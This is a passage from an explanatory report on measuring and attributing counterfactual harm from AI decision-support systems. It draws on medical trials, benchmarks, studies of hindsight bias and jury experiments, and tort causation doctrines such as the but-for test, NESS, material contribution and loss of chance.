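Testers need less information if they restrict how the AI can influence people. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give a person a shortlist of possible answers and require them to choose from it. The shortlist helps if it removes wrong answers the person might have chosen. But if it leaves out the right answer, a person who would have chosen that answer without the system will get the case wrong.

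They define counterfactual harm as the share of cases in which a person would have been right alone and wrong with the system. Richens and colleagues start from what happened with a system and ask what would have happened without it. Straitouri and colleagues start from unaided decisions and ask what would have happened with the system, so they can estimate the harm before anyone uses it. To do this, they have to assume something about how people choose when the right answer is on the list. They consider two assumptions about a shorter list and a longer one that contains it, where both include the right answer:

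- Counterfactual monotonicity: anyone who would choose correctly from the longer list would also have chosen correctly from the shorter one.
- Interventional monotonicity: people are at least as likely to choose correctly from the shorter list as from the longer one.

Under the assumption of counterfactual monotonicity, a shortlist does no harm if it includes the right answer. The harm is then the share of cases that people get right alone but for which the shortlist omits the right answer. Nobody can test this assumption, because that would require seeing the same person decide the same case from both the full list and the shortlist.

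An experiment can test interventional monotonicity, the weaker assumption, but this assumption gives only a range. The lower limit is the same share as before. The upper limit adds all cases where the shortlist includes the right answer and people working alone get it wrong. Under this assumption, when the shortlist includes the right answer, people make errors no more often with it than alone, so it cannot cause more errors in those cases than people make alone.

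For example, suppose people working alone get 77 of 100 cases right and 23 wrong. The shortlist omits the right answer in 5 cases, including 2 that they would have got right alone, so the lower limit is 2%. The shortlist includes the right answer in 20 of the 23 cases they get wrong alone, and adding these 20 to the 2 gives an upper limit of 22%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the limits is often large.

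A designer can reduce the harm by making the shortlist longer. To choose the length, Straitouri and colleagues use a set of n cases with known answers and unaided human decisions. If the shortlist would have harmed k of them, they accept that length only if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit on harm

With a limit of 1%, k must be 0 for 99 cases and can be up to 9 for 999 cases. This keeps the average harm on new cases within the limit if counterfactual monotonicity holds and the new cases and people resemble those in the set.

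They tested the method on ImageNet16H, a collection of 32,431 answers from 145 people who had sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories without help. They also used 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had chosen from shortlists. Every setting that shortened the list of 16 caused some harm. When the limit on harm was 1%, the settings that made people most accurate exceeded it, so a designer had to give up some accuracy to protect the people who would have been right alone. The experiments counted all mistakes as equally bad and used only one set of photographs, so they show that this trade-off can occur but not how large it would be in a hospital.

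In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), an expert first proposes a list of possible answers, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The designer limits how often the AI may remove the right answer when the expert's list includes it, and how often it may fail to add the right answer when the list does not. For the single diagnoses in Lehner and Yeo's matrix, these rates would be 1 in 14.5 (about 7%) and 3 in 5.5 (about 55%). Because the expert's list is recorded, there is no need to assume monotonicity. But the final decision can still be wrong even when the list includes the right diagnosis.

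Noorani and colleagues also point out that experts may change their proposals once they know how the AI behaves. A doctor might list more possibilities because she expects the AI to remove the bad ones. Her recorded list then no longer shows what she would have decided without the AI. To account for this, the researchers adjust their method after each case. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the approach to conversations in which the AI contributes several times. The AI's advice in one round can influence the human's answer in the next, so designers cannot set the thresholds beforehand from a fixed set of past cases.

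### AI-supported breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial of breast screening found a higher share of cancers with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares the trial's numbers of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Among nearly 106,000 women assigned at random, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard double reading. That is 12% fewer with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. This showed that AI support was not worse by more than 20%, the margin the researchers had set in advance. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got a clear result.

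The trial compares two ways of running a screening programme. In the AI group, the system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The results therefore show little about how one radiologist would perform with and without AI, but they are the results a health service needs to decide whether to change its programme.

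These totals are consistent with AI support having caused anywhere from 0 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women that double reading would have caught. The true figure is probably well below the maximum, because many interval cancers are invisible at screening and double reading would have missed those too. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. If the share was similar in Sweden, the upper limit would be about 0.5 per 1,000. This is a rough estimate, because cancers that radiologists miss when they rely on AI may be visible more often than other interval cancers.

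### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

A clinical officer in Nairobi named Njeri, who treats patients without a doctor present, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said, crediting an AI tool that checks her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she is right that she would have missed it without the tool, this would be a counterfactual hit.

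The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Three studies of it make different comparisons. All three tested versions based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, came closest to filling in the matrix. In the version they studied, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice, so the records contained their notes from before and after they received it. Doctors reviewed 1,469 visits and judged that the AI had given actively harmful advice in 115, and that clinicians had fully or partly adopted 67 of these recommendations in their final notes. In 118 visits, the advice fully or partly removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes. In the reviewers' judgement, the tool prevented more risks than it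 caused. But clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations, while the helpful advice removed a risk in only 22% of the cases where it could have.

The figures of 67 and 118 are only approximate counts of misses and hits, because the first notes show what a clinician had written when she asked for help, and she might have corrected them anyway. In 13 other visits, clinicians introduced a new risk unrelated to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues later checked the 37 recommendations with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistake already in the notes. If the clinician would have made the same mistake alone, endorsing it is an error but not a counterfactual miss. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful recommendations had led to a bad outcome for a patient.

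Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians who had a later version of the tool with clinicians who did not. Penda randomly assigned the clinicians to the two groups, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply about 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits with the tool and about 34.5 without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in it. Agreement between doctors who rated the same visit was only fair, so their ratings would be a poor basis for deciding which individual visits the tool had changed.

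The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access, in what the researchers call shadow mode, and recorded the warnings they would have received. These records show which of their mistakes the tool would have flagged, but not whether they would have acted on the warnings.

Shadow mode also showed that the clinicians with access were learning. At the start of the study, the tool's first response was a red alert, the most serious kind, in 45% of their visits. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians without access. Since these alerts came before the clinicians had seen any advice on that part of the visit, they had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes. Taking the tool away and measuring their unaided performance would therefore underestimate how much it had helped, whereas the same test would overestimate its benefit if clinicians had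 lost skill.

Neither study could show that patients recovered more often. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had an estimated 5 or so fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the range went from 13 fewer to 1 more. Reviewers rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group. A real effect would have been harder to detect because clinicians in the two groups shared clinics and could exchange ideas, and because a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool.

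Better decisions may have made little difference because most of these patients would have recovered anyway. *From model failure to system harm* uses the Kenyan results to argue for keeping three things separate: harmful outputs (115 recommendations), whether clinicians act on them (they adopted 67), and what happens to patients (no bad outcomes from these recommendations). All three results are correct, but each measures something different.

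### Benchmarks of harmful medical advice

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, cost much less than trials and can cover many models. They usually involve no patient and include no record of what anyone would have done without the AI. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Across 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools, following the AI's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which a system failed to recommend something the patient needed.

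Wu and colleagues also compared the systems with a doctor who does nothing. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, and all the systems did better. But this is a weak comparison, because these patients already had a doctor who was asking for help. Without the AI, she would have followed her own plan or waited for the specialist.

For a more realistic comparison, the researchers had 101 doctors work through six cases each, two of them without AI. Access to AI improved their scores, but the doctors often left out the AI's good suggestions and still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. No doctor worked through the same case both with and without AI, so the experiment shows the average improvement but not how often the AI led a doctor to abandon a correct plan.

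*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from bad advice separately from harm from leaving out something important. All six models tested scored higher for omissions. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for bad advice, so a test that looked only for dangerous statements would have rated it as nearly harmless. The scores come from Opus, an Anthropic model. Opus was also one of the six models tested and had the lowest average for omissions, so the ranking calls for some caution.

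Neither score accounts for what the user would have done without the AI, which mattered in the case of the chatbot that did not mention a dangerous drug combination. A benchmark could describe this for each case and score the AI's answer against it as well as against ideal advice.

### What a test report should state

A test report should give the comparison case, the net change in errors, and the numbers of counterfactual misses and counterfactual hits. If the testers have only totals, they can calculate a range. The table gives this range for some of the studies above, ignoring sampling error.

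| Study | Comparison case | Net change | Counterfactual misses | Counterfactual hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehner and Yeo, invented figures | The same clinicians unaided | 1.5 fewer missed cancers per 100 patients | 1 | 2.5 |
| Gommers and colleagues | Standard double reading | 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women | 0 to 1.55 | 0.21 to 1.76 |
| Korom and colleagues | Similar clinicians without the tool | 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors per 100 visits | 0 to 29 | 5.5 to 34.5 |
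| Agweyu and colleagues, before-and-after notes | The clinician's first notes | 51 fewer visits with a risk, out of 1,469 | About 67 | About 118 |

Errors were common in both groups studied by Korom and colleagues, so the range is very wide and nearly useless. It is still worth reporting because a reader who saw only "16% fewer diagnostic errors" might assume that the tool caused none. Testers who want a narrower range could have some clinicians record a provisional diagnosis before the tool responds, then compare their final error rate with that of colleagues who use the tool normally. If the rates are similar, recording a diagnosis first has probably not changed the clinicians' behaviour much, and the counts from this smaller group are a reasonable guide to the rest.

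## Judging a single case after the event

A test report can show that an AI system causes one missed cancer in every 100 patients, but it can't show which patient that was. In Lehner and Yeo's example, any of the four patients with a missed cancer may ask a hospital or a court whether the AI delayed her diagnosis. Whoever answers already knows that she had cancer and where it was, which makes it harder to judge what a radiologist would have seen without that knowledge.

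### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know that an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. The bias persisted when he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result.

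Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the decision-maker could not have known the outcome. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told participants about a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation on a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of such patients die from it. Participants had the same information as the doctor, but they still rated the decision more highly if the patient survived than if he died.

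In a review of the missed tumour, hindsight bias may convince a reviewer that the radiologist would have found the tumour alone, and so lead the reviewer to mistake version B for version A. The radiologist made the same decision on the same information in versions A and D, but outcome bias may lead the reviewer to blame her more for trusting the AI in A, where the patient lost a cure, than in D, where a colleague caught the mistake the same day.

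In 2000 the radiologist Leonard Berlin described a malpractice suit over a missed cancer in which AI played no part. As Lehner and Yeo summarise it, the defence and its expert witnesses argued that nobody could have read the image correctly without already knowing where the cancer was, and that radiologists who claimed they would have seen it were showing hindsight bias. The plaintiff won more than $800,000. Hindsight may have misled the jurors, or the radiologist may really have been careless, but the jurors had no good way to tell which. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Berlin as writing elsewhere that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and even jurors can see it, "it is not easy to convince them" to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

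Looking at the image again does not show how likely the radiologist was to notice the tumour on an ordinary working day. According to HealthExec's *ARRS*, a report of a talk by Berlin, studies from 1960 to 1992 found that between 40% and 90% of missed lung cancers were detectable when someone reviewed the chest X-rays. A plaintiff can cite this as proof that missed cancers are usually visible, while a defendant can cite it as proof that radiologists at good hospitals often miss visible cancers.

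Expert witnesses may not be much better than jurors at judging a case after the event. Health Imaging's *Hindsight is 20-20* reports a study led by Stephen Littlefair of the University of Sydney. The study suggested that radiologists who know the outcome, and so expect an abnormality, may be biased when they read images and when they testify about a colleague's mistake.

### Appeal judges and people later cleared by DNA

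Reviewers rarely find out whether they were wrong. They can when DNA testing clears a prisoner whose conviction courts had already reviewed. In *Judging Innocence*, Garrett (2008) studied the first 200 American prisoners cleared by DNA testing and found written court decisions from the appeals and later challenges of 133 of them.

Courts had ruled that an error at trial was harmless for 43 of the 133 (32%). For 21 (16%), a court had agreed that the complaint was valid but refused to help because the error was harmless. Courts had referred to the person's guilt in 67 cases (50%) and called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" in 13 (10%).

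Garrett also matched the innocent prisoners with other people convicted of the same types of crime in the same states and period, none of whom had a DNA test. In that group, courts found an error harmless for 26% and called the evidence overwhelming for 8%. The judges therefore expressed at least as much confidence about people who turned out to be innocent as about the others, though nobody knows how many of the others were also innocent.

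Two courts could also read the same case differently. An Oklahoma jury convicted Ron Williamson of murder in 1988, partly because prosecutors presented an account of a dream as a confession. *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the state's appeal court ruled in 1991 that the errors at his trial were harmless because other evidence outweighed them. A federal court overturned the conviction in 1995, and Garrett reports that it cited the "weakness of the case" against him. DNA tests cleared Williamson in 1999 and identified a key prosecution witness as the killer.

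These figures do not show how often harmless-error rulings are wrong. Garrett started with people already known to be innocent, so the sample leaves out every guilty defendant for whom such a ruling was correct. It also leaves out innocent people whom courts freed without DNA evidence and those who could never get a DNA test. All 200 were convicted of rape or murder, which are unusually likely to leave biological evidence. Wetmore points out that even then, the police have often failed to preserve it.

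Proof of innocence also does not show that a particular error changed the verdict. Mistaken eyewitnesses helped to convict 79% of the 200, and a jury that believed the eyewitness might have convicted even without some other error. A court could therefore be right that the jury would have reached the same verdict, even if it was wrong about the defendant's guilt. Wetmore overlooks this in writing that DNA evidence demonstrated that the trial errors had contributed to James Tillman's conviction. Tillman had complained about the judge's instructions on how to assess the victim's identification of him. The DNA tests showed that he was innocent, but not that jurors with better instructions would have doubted the victim.

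The evidence that remains after an error is set aside may itself be a result of the error. Christopher Tapp confessed to a murder in Idaho after long interrogations in which the police gave him details of the crime. An appeal court agreed that the police had obtained some of his statements unlawfully, but it ruled the error harmless, partly because he had repeated his admissions in later interviews. Investigators later traced the real killer through genetic genealogy. The court had treated the later admissions as separate support for the verdict, although the earlier interrogations may have produced them. Reviewers of an AI error can make the same mistake. If a radiologist writes "lungs clear" after reading the AI's false report, her note is poor evidence that she would have reached that conclusion alone.

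### How people judge mistakes made with AI

Several experiments have kept the mistake and the injury the same and changed only the part that AI played. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share of participants who sided with the patient depended on what they heard about the AI:

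| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and its negative results are wrong at a stated rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The researchers call the increase when the AI was right an "AI penalty". Some of it may be reasonable, since a correct AI reading is evidence that the bleed was detectable. But the reading does not show that a competent human would have detected the bleed, because AI can find things that people can't. The drop to a third suggests that jurors become more forgiving when they learn that misses are a normal part of reading scans.

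Jurors also judge a radiologist by what he did before reaching the wrong answer. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes an experiment with nearly 300 mock jurors, again about a missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty when he had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when he had reviewed it twice. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore why. Jurors may see the second review as a sign of care.

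In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 trial judges, nearly all of them American, a short description of a taxi hitting a pedestrian. Glare from a mirrored building had interfered with either a human driver's vision or a self-driving car's sensors, and the judges read that both kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. In the first study, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, judges assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human driver. The pedestrian could recover nothing if she was more than half to blame, so 67% of the judges in the self-driving version would have awarded her damages, compared with 51% in the human version.

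In the second study, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. For the same injuries, they awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a human drove. The median was $100,000 in both versions, so the gap in the averages came mostly from the extremes. For example, 13% of judges awarded nothing when a human was driving, compared with 6% when the car drove itself.

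People do not always blame the machine more, however, and blame seems to depend heavily on the details of the case. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues found that participants blamed a driverless car more than a human driver for identical crashes in five of six scenarios, but blamed the human much more in the sixth. Results also conflict when a person and a machine share control. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that when both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more, whichever of them was the main driver. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more.

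*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* studied the alternatives people imagine when a driverless car is in an accident that was not its fault. People noticed most that the person inside had no control. They imagined that person with more control and concluded that the accident would have been avoided. They therefore held the company behind the driverless car more liable than either the driver or the manufacturer of an ordinary car in the same position. People who distrusted driverless cars were more likely to reason this way.

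This is a but-for comparison, and in some crashes it will be correct. If another driver runs a red light, an alert person might notice in time and brake, but a typical driver might not, and one looking at a phone would do no better than the computer. People who picture only the alert driver are comparing the car with an unusually good human, much as a patient might compare an AI's reading of a scan with that of the best radiologist in the country.

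All these experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. They are better evidence that information about AI can change how people judge the same mistake.

### Misses are investigated and hits are not

A hospital usually reviews a missed cancer but has little reason to review a correct diagnosis. It is therefore far more likely to notice a patient the AI harmed than one the AI saved. Lehner and Yeo show how this could lead an institution to reject a system that is good for patients.

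They start by giving each diagnosis a value: 2 for finding a cancer, −10 for missing one, 1 for correctly clearing a healthy patient and −1 for a false alarm. With the AI, the average value per patient is

0.16 × 2 − 0.04 × 10 + 0.64 × 1 − 0.16 × 1 = 0.40

Without it, the average is

0.145 × 2 − 0.055 × 10 + 0.62 × 1 − 0.18 × 1 = 0.18

On these figures, the AI more than doubles the value of the diagnoses. Lehner and Yeo then add the effects on the institution when somebody notices that the AI changed a decision. They multiply the frequency of each kind of change by the chance that anyone notices it and by the resulting gain or loss. A noticed miss counts as a loss of 30, because it may lead to a reprimand and a lawsuit, while a noticed hit brings some good publicity.

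| What the AI caused | Cases per 10,000 patients | Chance that someone notices | Value to the institution if noticed | Effect on the average per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed cancer | 100 | 80% | −30 | −0.240 |
| A cancer found | 250 | 1% | 5 | +0.001 |
| A false alarm | 700 | 10% | −2 | −0.014 |
| A false alarm avoided | 900 | 1% | 5 | +0.005 |

The four effects total about −0.25, which reduces the value of using the AI from 0.40 to 0.15. This is below the 0.18 the institution gets without the AI, so a manager who looked only at these numbers would reject the system.

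The inputs are all invented for illustration, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If a noticed miss counted as a loss of 26 instead of 30, the value would be just over 0.18 and the institution would keep the AI. The result depends even more on the assumption that reviewers notice some kinds of change more often than others. If they noticed 80% of each of the four kinds, the value would rise to about 0.51. The calculation shows how a rational institution could reject a beneficial system, but it is not evidence that hospitals do so.

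It also shows how misleading a file of known cases can be. For every 10,000 patients, the AI leads clinicians to find 250 cancers and miss 100. The hospital's records would include about 80 of the misses and only two or three of the finds. Hindsight bias could make the AI look even worse. Of every four cancers that clinicians miss with the AI, they would have missed three without it. If reviewers wrongly decide that the clinician would have found one of those three, they will blame the AI for twice as many misses as it caused.

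Lehner and Yeo see the same imbalance in the history of Cruise. After one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, California withdrew the company's licence. General Motors, which owned Cruise, took the taxis off the road everywhere, and about a year later it stopped investing in them. If the taxis really were at fault in far fewer accidents than human drivers, they had also spared some people from injury, but nobody could identify those people.

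How an institution uses a system affects which errors it can discover. Lehner and Yeo imagine a parole board that replaces COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, with a more accurate one. If someone the new program recommended for release commits a serious crime, journalists may find that COMPAS would have recommended against it. But if the board follows the new program and keeps a dangerous person in prison whom COMPAS would have recommended for release, no crime happens and nobody investigates. Lehner and Yeo suggest giving the board both recommendations. Some people will then be released against the new program's recommendation and commit crimes, which will reveal COMPAS's mistakes too. A hospital could get a similar benefit by reviewing a random sample of correct diagnoses along with all the missed ones.

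### Re-running the AI

Investigators can sometimes test what would have happened instead of asking experts to imagine it. This is easiest when a computer made the decision. Suppose a bank's AI system misreads an applicant's income and rejects her loan application. If the bank has kept the model, its settings and all its inputs, an investigator can correct the income and run the model again.

One run is not enough, because the output of many AI systems is partly random. Suppose the investigator reruns the application many times, and the system approves it in 70% of runs with the correct income and 20% with the wrong one. The error made rejection more likely, but the applicant wants to know whether she would have got the loan without it.

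Of 100 applicants in exactly her position, the system would approve 20 and reject 80 with the wrong income, and would approve 70 with the correct income. At most 20 of those 70 would be approved even with the wrong income, so the error accounts for between 50 and 70 of the 80 rejections. The chance that the error made the difference for this applicant is therefore between 50/80 and 70/80, or about 63% to 88%. Further runs would make the 70% and 20% more precise, but they would not narrow this range, because no run shows what the system would have done with the correct income on the original occasion.

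The method also requires the original model and a complete log. The vendor may have withdrawn or changed the model, and the log may leave out a document that the system looked up. Even with both, an investigator can't re-run the user's decisions. In the case of the chatbot that did not mention a dangerous drug combination, the investigator can easily produce a reply that includes the warning, but it is much harder to learn whether the user would have heeded it. She can say what she would have done, but she now knows what the drugs did to her. Showing the corrected reply to other people would reveal how users generally respond, but not how she would have. In a longer conversation, her later messages are also unreliable evidence of what she would have done, because she wrote them in response to the original reply.

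### Reconstructing a crash

After a road accident, investigators can use the car's recordings and measurements of the scene to build a computer simulation. They first check that it reproduces the actual crash, then rerun it with the error corrected or with a model of a human driver in place of the automated system.

Whether a human driver would have avoided a crash can depend on small assumptions about that driver. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead. Braking slows the car by 7.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 15 metres to stop after the driver brakes. A driver who takes 0.8 seconds to react travels 12 metres before braking and stops 3 metres short of the pedestrian. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds travels 22.5 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. Both reaction times are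 plausible, so a finding that a human would have stopped needs to specify the reaction time assumed. Running the simulation with the whole range of reaction times would instead give the probability that a human would have stopped.

The investigator also has to predict how other people would have reacted. If the simulated car brakes earlier, the pedestrian may step back or the driver behind may fail to stop, but the recordings show only how they reacted to what the car really did. The car's cameras also recorded the road only from its actual path, so the further the simulated car departs from that path, the more of the scene the investigator has to invent.

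### Blind re-reading

For a missed tumour, the closest equivalent is to mix the original scan with others, most of them normal, and give them to radiologists who know nothing about the case, including that one scan is the subject of a complaint. They therefore lack the knowledge that makes the tumour look obvious. If 18 out of 20 find it, the claim that nobody could have seen it is hard to believe. If only two do, the reviewers who called it obvious were probably relying on hindsight.

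Results in between are less informative. If 6 out of 20 readers find the tumour, the best estimate is that 30% of similar radiologists would, but with so few readers the true figure could easily be from about 15% to 50%. The readers may also look more carefully than usual because they know they are being tested, or less carefully because no patient depends on them. A set containing too many tumours would also make them more alert.

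Fresh readers show how visible the tumour was to radiologists in general, but the patient is asking about the radiologist on duty, who may have been better or worse than most. Her past results on similar scans would help adjust the estimate, but they can't show whether she was tired that afternoon.

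## Liability when causation is uncertain

In a civil case, a court only has to find what would probably have happened, a standard called the balance of probabilities. It can therefore decide a damages claim without knowing how tired the radiologist was that afternoon. The law treats the more likely outcome as a fact, so the court will find that she would have detected the tumour if the judge puts the chance of that at 51%, and that she would have missed it if the judge puts it at 49%.

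A patient who sues for negligence has to prove breach, loss and causation. Breach means that the defendant owed her reasonable care and did not provide it. An AI system's error does not prove breach by itself, because a hospital may have chosen a good system and used it properly. Loss means an injury that the law compensates, such as an early death or a year without wages. To prove causation, she usually has to meet the but-for test by showing that the loss would not have happened without the breach.

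Claims often fail on causation because the patient has to prove what would have happened without the error, and she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

*Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case from the 1960s, is the standard example. Three night watchmen came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea that, unknown to them, contained arsenic. The doctor on duty did not examine them and told them, through a nurse, to go home and see their own doctors. William Barnett died a few hours later. The judge found the doctor negligent, but Barnett's widow lost because the hospital could not have given Barnett the antidote in time.

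### Versions A to C in court

In version A of the missed tumour, the patient wins on causation because the radiologist would have found the tumour and doctors would have cured it. She can claim for the 18 years she lost. A real patient would have to prove both steps. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the radiologist would have found the tumour and a 70% chance that treatment would then have worked. The chance of both is only 49%. Courts usually decide the two questions one at a time, so the patient would win on each and receive full damages, whereas a judge who multiplied the chances would award her nothing.

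In version B, the result depends on what the patient says the defendant did wrong. If she says the hospital was wrong to let the AI system replace a human reading, the court asks what would have happened if a radiologist had done the reading. The radiologist would have missed the tumour, so the claim seems to fail.

The hospital cannot always avoid liability this way. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who then suffered brain damage. She said she would not have put a tube in his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the claim could still succeed if leaving out the tube would itself have been negligent. The claim failed because responsible experts supported not using a tube. In version B, the hospital therefore has no defence if the radiologist would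 have missed a tumour that any competent colleague would see.

If the patient instead sues the vendor over a defect in the system, the court compares her outcome with what would have happened without the defect. A correct report would have led to a cure, so the radiologist's skill makes no difference, and she can win against the vendor even if she loses against the hospital.

Version C resembles Barnett's case. No treatment would have saved the patient, so nobody owes damages for her death. She might recover something for pain that earlier care would have relieved. It would be harder to claim for the loss of months in which she could have planned for her death. In *Shaw v Kovac* (2017), the English Court of Appeal refused to award a separate sum for loss of autonomy to the family of a man whose doctors had not properly informed him about an operation.

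### Several sufficient causes

Under the but-for test, nobody is liable when two causes were each enough to do the damage. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire started by a railway engine merged with a fire from another source and burned the plaintiff's land. The state's supreme court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material or substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have burned the land anyway.

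Many American courts adopted the phrase "substantial factor", which gives juries little guidance. California's standard jury instruction defines it as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. The instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, but judges omit that sentence when two independent causes were each sufficient to cause the harm. In most California cases, the but-for test therefore still applies as part of the substantial-factor test. This matters because many of the suits against OpenAI are in California.

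The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, which lawyers call the NESS test, a condition is a cause of an outcome if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. For the Minnesota fire, one such set contains the railway's fire, the dry land and the wind, but not the other fire. These conditions were enough to burn the land, but the dry land and the wind alone were not, so the railway's fire was a cause. By the same reasoning, the other fire was also a cause.

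The hospital calls a patient back only when both of its AI systems flag a tumour. Under the NESS test, each system's false report that there was no tumour was clearly a cause of the patient's missed treatment. Either report, together with the hospital's rule and the untreated tumour, was enough to deprive her of treatment, although correcting only one would have changed nothing. A court therefore has two defendants it can order to pay compensation.

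In version B, the false report is also a cause of the late diagnosis under Wright's test. The radiologist's own mistake cannot be part of a set of actual conditions, because she never made it. But the patient may still recover no money even if she proves causation. She would have fared no better without the false report, and Wright considers that separately, under damages.

*Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932) shows how much damages can depend on what would otherwise have happened. A boy lost his balance on a bridge in New Hampshire and grabbed a power company's wire, which electrocuted him. The court held that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the company owed nothing for the years he lost. If he would have survived the fall with a disability, it owed only what he would have earned with that disability.

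### Material contribution

Some injuries build up from several sources, and nobody can tell whether they would have happened without the defendant's share. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had developed lung disease from dust. Some of the dust came from equipment that his employer had failed to ventilate properly, and some came from a process for which the employer was not at fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the wrongful dust had materially contributed to the disease. Wardlaw did not have to prove that he would have stayed healthy without that dust.

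*Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016) applied the idea to a delay in treatment. A man with appendicitis waited too long for surgery while an infection spread and damaged his heart and lungs. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some overseas territories, found that the hospital's delay had materially contributed to the damage. An AI triage system that wrongly gave such a patient low priority could lead to a similar finding.

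The doctrine helps less with the missed tumour. Infection built up throughout Williams's wait, and the hospital was at fault for part of it. But if a patient would have died of her cancer at the same time with prompt treatment, the delay contributed nothing to her death. If nobody knows whether prompt treatment would have worked, the claimant can prove only that the delay increased the patient's risk. English courts have accepted that as enough in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) and later cases, but they have largely limited the exception to diseases caused by asbestos.

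### A chance of survival cut from 39% to 25%

The loss of chance doctrine compensates patients for the reduction in their chance of a better outcome. The best-known American case is *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983). Leslie Herskovits had lung cancer, which Group Health's doctors failed to diagnose for about six months. He later died. His family's expert put his chance of surviving five years at 39% with prompt diagnosis and 25% after the delay.

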